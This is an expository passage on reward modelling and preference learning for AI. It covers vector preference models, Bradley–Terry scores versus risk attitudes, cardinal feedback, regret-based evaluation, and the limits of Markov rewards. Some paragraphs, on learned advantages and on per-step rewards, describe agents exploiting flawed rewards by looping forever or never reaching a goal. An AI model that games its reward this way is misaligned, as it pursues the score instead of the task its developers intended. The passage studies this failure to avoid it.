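A developer with a reward model can generate 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score. With a vector model, she must also choose what to compare them against. GPO scores each response by its average log-odds of being preferred to responses sampled from the current policy, so the scores change as the policy changes. In the uneven cycle, C scores highest when the policy mostly writes A, B when it mostly writes C, and A when it mostly writes B.

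This also makes it harder to measure progress. Each new policy may beat the one before it, yet the third may still lose to the first. To detect this, developers would have to keep the old policies and test each new one against all of them.

Vector models are also harder to audit. Someone who wants to know what a reward model encourages can sort a million responses by score and read those at the top. With a vector model, the same responses form about 500 billion pairs, and there may be no top response. The numbers in the vectors are little help by themselves, because rotating all the vectors in a plane by the same angle changes every number without changing any preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of numbers may represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, but their experiments test only the whole model's performance.

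An auditor could recover a single score by choosing a fixed set of reference responses to each prompt and calculating every response's average log-odds against them. This takes little computation, because the average equals the log-odds against the average of the reference vectors. The score would depend on the reference set, but she could sort responses by it and then look for pairs in which the model strongly prefers the response with the lower score.

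## Learned rewards applied to uncertain outcomes

Reinforcement learning averages a reward model's scores as if they were utilities for gambles, although annotators usually compare finished responses, which involve no chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes this mismatch and warns that it may lead to worse policies.

### Identical comparisons and opposite gambles

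Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A is a complete and correct answer, B is advice to ask a pharmacist, and C is a confident answer with a dangerous error. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these rates.

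The chatbot can write B or attempt a full answer, which is equally likely to turn out to be A or C. Ana thinks B is exactly as good as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, while Ben thinks it is exactly as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C.

| | C | B | A | Average for an attempt | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Equal |
| Ana's utilities | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | Attempt |
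| Ben's utilities | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | B |

If attempts succeeded 60% of the time, training would favour them, but Ben would still want the chatbot to write B. More comparisons of the three responses can't reveal this disagreement, because the utilities depend on which risks evaluators would accept. The choice rates depend instead on how often evaluators misread a response, hurry or change their minds.

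Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which choice rates don't show how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns about the same score difference to both improvements.

### When choice rates are enough

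*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the usual justification for using comparisons. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model with total reward as the score, their choice rates reveal the differences in total reward between courses of behaviour, and these differences determine which policy has the highest expected total. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the quantity governing evaluators' errors is also the one whose average they want to maximise, which is not true for Ana and Ben.

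Skalse and colleagues stress that the information about scale comes from the exact form of the noise. A perfectly reliable evaluator can therefore reveal less about the scale than one who errs in the assumed pattern. If Ana and Ben never made mistakes, their comparisons would show only that A is better than B and B better than C, not by how much.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that comparisons between lotteries determine the total reward of each course of behaviour, up to a positive linear rescaling. A developer could therefore tell Ana from Ben by asking about gambles, as Bonanno's interviewer does. If Ana and Ben answered without error, seven choices between B and gambles on A and C would locate each person's utility for B to within one percentage point, because each choice halves the range of possible values. Their answers may also reflect how they weight probabilities. If Ben overweights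 a small chance of harm, as rank-dependent utility allows, an analyst who assumes expected utility will overestimate how much he values B.

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores, not their scale. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that pairwise comparisons support any true numerical reward beyond the order. They therefore judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response beats one from a reference model, with ties counting as half.

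A win rate requires only a ranking of the responses, but it still implies an attitude to gambles. Suppose A ranks above B and B above C, ties count as half a win, and the reference model writes A 5% of the time, B 80% and C 15%. Then A has a win rate of 97.5%, B 55% and C 7.5%. A gamble with an even chance of A or C averages 52.5%, so B is better. If the reference model instead wrote A 15% of the time and C 5%, the gamble would average 47.5% and B only 45%. The reference model plays the role of the random benchmark in Castagnoli and Li Calzi's reading of expected utility. Whether the gamble is worth taking therefore depends on how often the reference model writes each response, which has nothing to do with how dangerous C is.

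### Cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find a developer's preferred language model from labels that record only which response is better. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another is slightly better written on two other prompts. The second version wins two of the three comparisons. A developer who values the correction at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2 should choose the first version, but one who values all three equally should choose the second. Both developers would give the same labels, so any method that uses only the labels will choose the wrong version for one of them.

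This is also a choice between gambles, because the developers don't know which prompt the next user will send. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores is harmless, as before, but multiplying one prompt's scores by 10 makes that prompt count ten times as much.

To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and the annotators reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The researchers divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation, then fitted differences in reward to these amounts rather than to choice rates.

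In the most direct test, annotators judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, which uses the stated amounts, selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the annotator was indifferent in 12 of these, and that the method using stated amounts selected the preferred model in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that the order of preference lacks, although the same people judged both the responses and the models, and may have tried to be consistent.

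The results from training a full language model were weaker. The trained models agreed with the annotators on 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighting the pairs by stated payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The gain over DPO was concentrated on the pairs that mattered most to annotators, as intended, but both models were close to chance.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This objection is less convincing because the model requires logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses. Their distribution combines thousands of different pairs, whose average differences could be distributed in almost any way.

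### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Even an accurate measure of how much people value an improvement may not determine which gambles they would accept. Economists have long disagreed about this. Bernoulli attributed people's caution about gambles to extra money being worth less to them the more they have, while Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued that the utility function in expected utility theory describes only choices under risk.

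Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, propose a way to separate the two. They imagine a second good that can serve as a yardstick for the value of money. It has to meet two conditions. When nothing is uncertain, a person ranks combinations of money m and the yardstick good y by f(m) + y, for some increasing function f. And the amount of y that she has never affects her choices between gambles on money. If she also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, her utility function must be

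u(m, y) = g(f(m) + y),

where g is either linear or the exponential function with constant absolute risk aversion α. The function f describes how much she values money, and α describes her attitude to "pure risk".

For example, two people may both value money by f(m) = ln m. The first has α = 0, so her utility is ln m and her relative risk aversion is 1. The second has α = 1, so his utility is 1 − 1/m, up to a constant, and his relative risk aversion is 2. He values money exactly as she does but accepts fewer gambles. Someone on Friedman's side could reply that f only describes trade-offs between money and another good, and that calling it the value of money is an interpretation.

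The same method applies to Whitfill and Slocum's payments, with money as the yardstick and f as the value of a response. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay 5 dollars to replace C with B and another 5 to replace B with A. On a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, the utility of B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−5α)).

It is 0.9 for Ben if his α is 0.44 per dollar, and 0.3 for Ana if hers is −0.17. Once the payments are known, asking each person one question about a lottery would determine their α and therefore their utilities for all responses. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the best model given enough data, but they assume in the proof that α is zero.

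But if Ben's α is 0.44 per dollar, he must also refuse an even chance of losing 5 dollars or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious about 5 dollars. It is more likely that his caution about medical harm doesn't extend to small bets, which would make money a poor measure for these responses. Asking him directly about gambles on responses would avoid this problem.

### Total reward or regret

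In robotics and games, evaluators often compare short clips of behaviour instead of complete outcomes. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret:

regret = V(start) − (total reward during the clip) − V(end).

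V is the highest expected total reward an agent could still obtain from a given position. This formula applies when the results of actions are certain. A clip in which every decision is the best available has zero regret.

One example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, a car on a clear road turns towards the wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, a car that was already heading for the wall escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is -50 for a crash and -1 for a scrape.

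| Measure | Car about to crash | Car that escapes | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | 0 | −1 | About to crash |
| Regret | 50 | 0 | Escapes |
| Total reward plus V(end) | −50 | −1 | Escapes |

Comparing clips by total reward can also leave the task undetermined. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If evaluators always compare clips of equal length, a reward function that gives 2 more points for every step would fit their choices equally well. But the agent would then gain 1 point per step and do best by never reaching the goal.

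When results are uncertain, regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best action, so lucky outcomes don't count. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 500. Its average return is −0.5. An evaluator who judges clips by total reward would almost always choose a clip of someone winning over a clip of someone not buying. She would do the same if the prize were 2,000, which would make the ticket worth buying. Her choices therefore provide very little information about which ticket to buy. An evaluator who judges by regret would choose the non-buyer's clip 62% of the time if the prize were 500 and 27% of the time if it were 2,000.

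An evaluator who compares clips by regret has already weighed the chances herself, so her answers contain information about gambles. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies even if evaluators never make errors. Comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee this when evaluators make no errors. The researchers also collected people's choices between clips from a simple simulated world, and regret predicted these choices better than total reward did.

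The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, but they may be wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot searching for treasure on a grid. An evaluator prefers a clip in which the robot moves left because she believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. In fact, the left side is a dead end. If the agent learns from her choice on the assumption that she knows this, it will infer that she values being on the left for its own sake.

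Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest the measure in the last row of the table, where V is now what the evaluator believes will follow. Training fits V separately from the reward, so her mistake about the grid affects V and leaves the reward correct. This measure also differs from regret when clips start in different positions. Perfect play from a hopeless chess position has no regret, but a player who is still winning after a small mistake has better prospects.

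They prove that a reward fitted in this way also gives the evaluator's preferences between lotteries over infinite courses of behaviour. The theorem assumes that some reward represents these preferences, and that she judges each clip by the lottery over what she imagines will come next. Her comparisons of clips are therefore already comparisons of lotteries, which is why the theorem does not contradict the case of Ana and Ben.

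### Mistaking advantage for reward

If evaluators judge by regret while developers assume they judge by total reward, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function instead of the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. An action's advantage is its expected total reward, assuming the best decisions afterwards, minus the expected total of the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

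An agent trained with the exact advantage as its reward will still behave correctly, because the highest total it can get is zero, which it achieves by always taking the best action. Small errors in the learned function can be harmful, however. If ten positions form a loop and the best action in each has a learned advantage of 0.1 instead of 0, the agent gains 1 point per lap and may circle forever. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each position, which avoids this problem and requires no further reinforcement learning.

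An advantage also depends on the environment, even when the goal does not. Turning towards the brick wall has a large negative advantage because of the crash that follows. If someone removed the wall, an agent trained with the old advantages as rewards would still avoid that part of the road.

Knox and colleagues apply this interpretation to chatbots. Developers learn scores for individual responses within a conversation, then often train the language model as if the conversation ended after each response. This makes little sense if the scores are rewards, because the benefit of a good response may come later in the conversation, but it is reasonable if they are advantages, because the annotator has already considered where the conversation is likely to go.

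### When the total matters

Suppose someone wants a total of at least 2 and cares about nothing else. At the last step, an agent can take a sure 1 or an even chance of 0 or 2. The better choice depends on the total the agent already has.

| Already banked | Chance of reaching 2 with the sure 1 | Chance of reaching 2 with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't include the running total, the agent faces the same state and the same two actions in both rows, so the same action has the higher expected reward in both. No Markov reward can then make the agent gamble in the first row and play safe in the second.

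The solution is to include the running total in the state and give a reward of 1 at the end if the total is at least 2. The expected reward then equals the probability in the table. However, including the total increases the number of states. If each of 100 steps can yield any whole number of points from 0 to 9, there are 901 possible totals, though here the agent only needs to know whether the total is 0, 1, or at least 2.

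Even when someone's choices don't depend on past gains, a single reward function may not represent all her preferences. For example, she might rank sure sequences of gains by their total but prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, whatever she has already gained. To reproduce that choice at a single step, a new reward r must satisfy r(1) > (r(0) + r(2))/2. Receiving 1 twice would then earn more reward than receiving 0 and then 2, although she is indifferent between them because the gains add up to 2 either way.

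Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, the total under one is a positive linear rescaling of the total under the other. So if a person's utility is a logarithmic, exponential, power or quadratic function of total reward, and is not linear, no Markov reward has that utility as its total.

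Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some lower limit on γ is. For example, suppose γ is 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward but 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. The first step at which two sequences differ always outweighs all later steps, so both rewards rank all sequences in the same order. But the totals for repeating each action forever are 0, 1.11 and 2.22 under the first reward and 0, 1.11 and 1.67 under the second, and no linear rescaling relates them.

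The theorem also implies that error-free comparisons of long sequences can reveal more than a ranking. An evaluator who is indifferent between a sequence with rewards 1 and 1 and a sequence with rewards 0 and 2 has shown that the three reward levels are evenly spaced, but not that she is neutral towards risks to the total. In Alaoui and Penta's theory, α supplies this missing information.

### What Markov rewards can express

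Another obstacle, besides uncertain results, is that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found such tasks for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. One example is always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

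In a simple case, an agent passes through two corridors and should keep left in both or right in both. The total rewards for left–left and right–right add up to the same amount as those for left–right and right–left, because each sum includes every corridor's left and right reward once. So the two consistent policies can't both earn more than the two inconsistent ones. The solution is again to add something to the state, here the side the agent chose in the first corridor.

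Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

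Similarly, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a way of combining several objectives only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose one action earns a point for helpfulness and another earns a point for safety, and a developer wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible. Choosing between the actions by tossing a coin averages 0.5 on both objectives, while always taking the same action leaves one average at 0. But under a single reward, the coin toss earns the average of the two actions' rewards, so it can't score higher than both actions.

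Other researchers have asked what conditions on preferences guarantee a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate report that Pitis (2019) and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) added axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that Bowling and colleagues then generalised the results to cover discounted rewards, long-run averages and tasks that end.

Adding up rewards imposes an extra requirement, which is easiest to see without discounting. Let t be a single step and let X and Y be two possible continuations. An even chance of "t, then X" or Y must be as good as an even chance of "t, then Y" or X, because both have the same expected total. The person who wants a total of at least 2 violates this condition. If t and X each yield 1 and Y yields 0, that person prefers the first gamble, because it reaches 2 half the time and the second never does.

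These limits matter less if each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then includes its history. Skalse and Abate allow this exception for tree-shaped environments, but object that designing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward may not carry over to another.

A language model writing a single response is in such a tree, since its state is the prompt and all the text so far. A reward model that scores complete responses can therefore represent any utility function over them, including Ben's. It cannot learn his caution, however, because the developers never asked him about a gamble.
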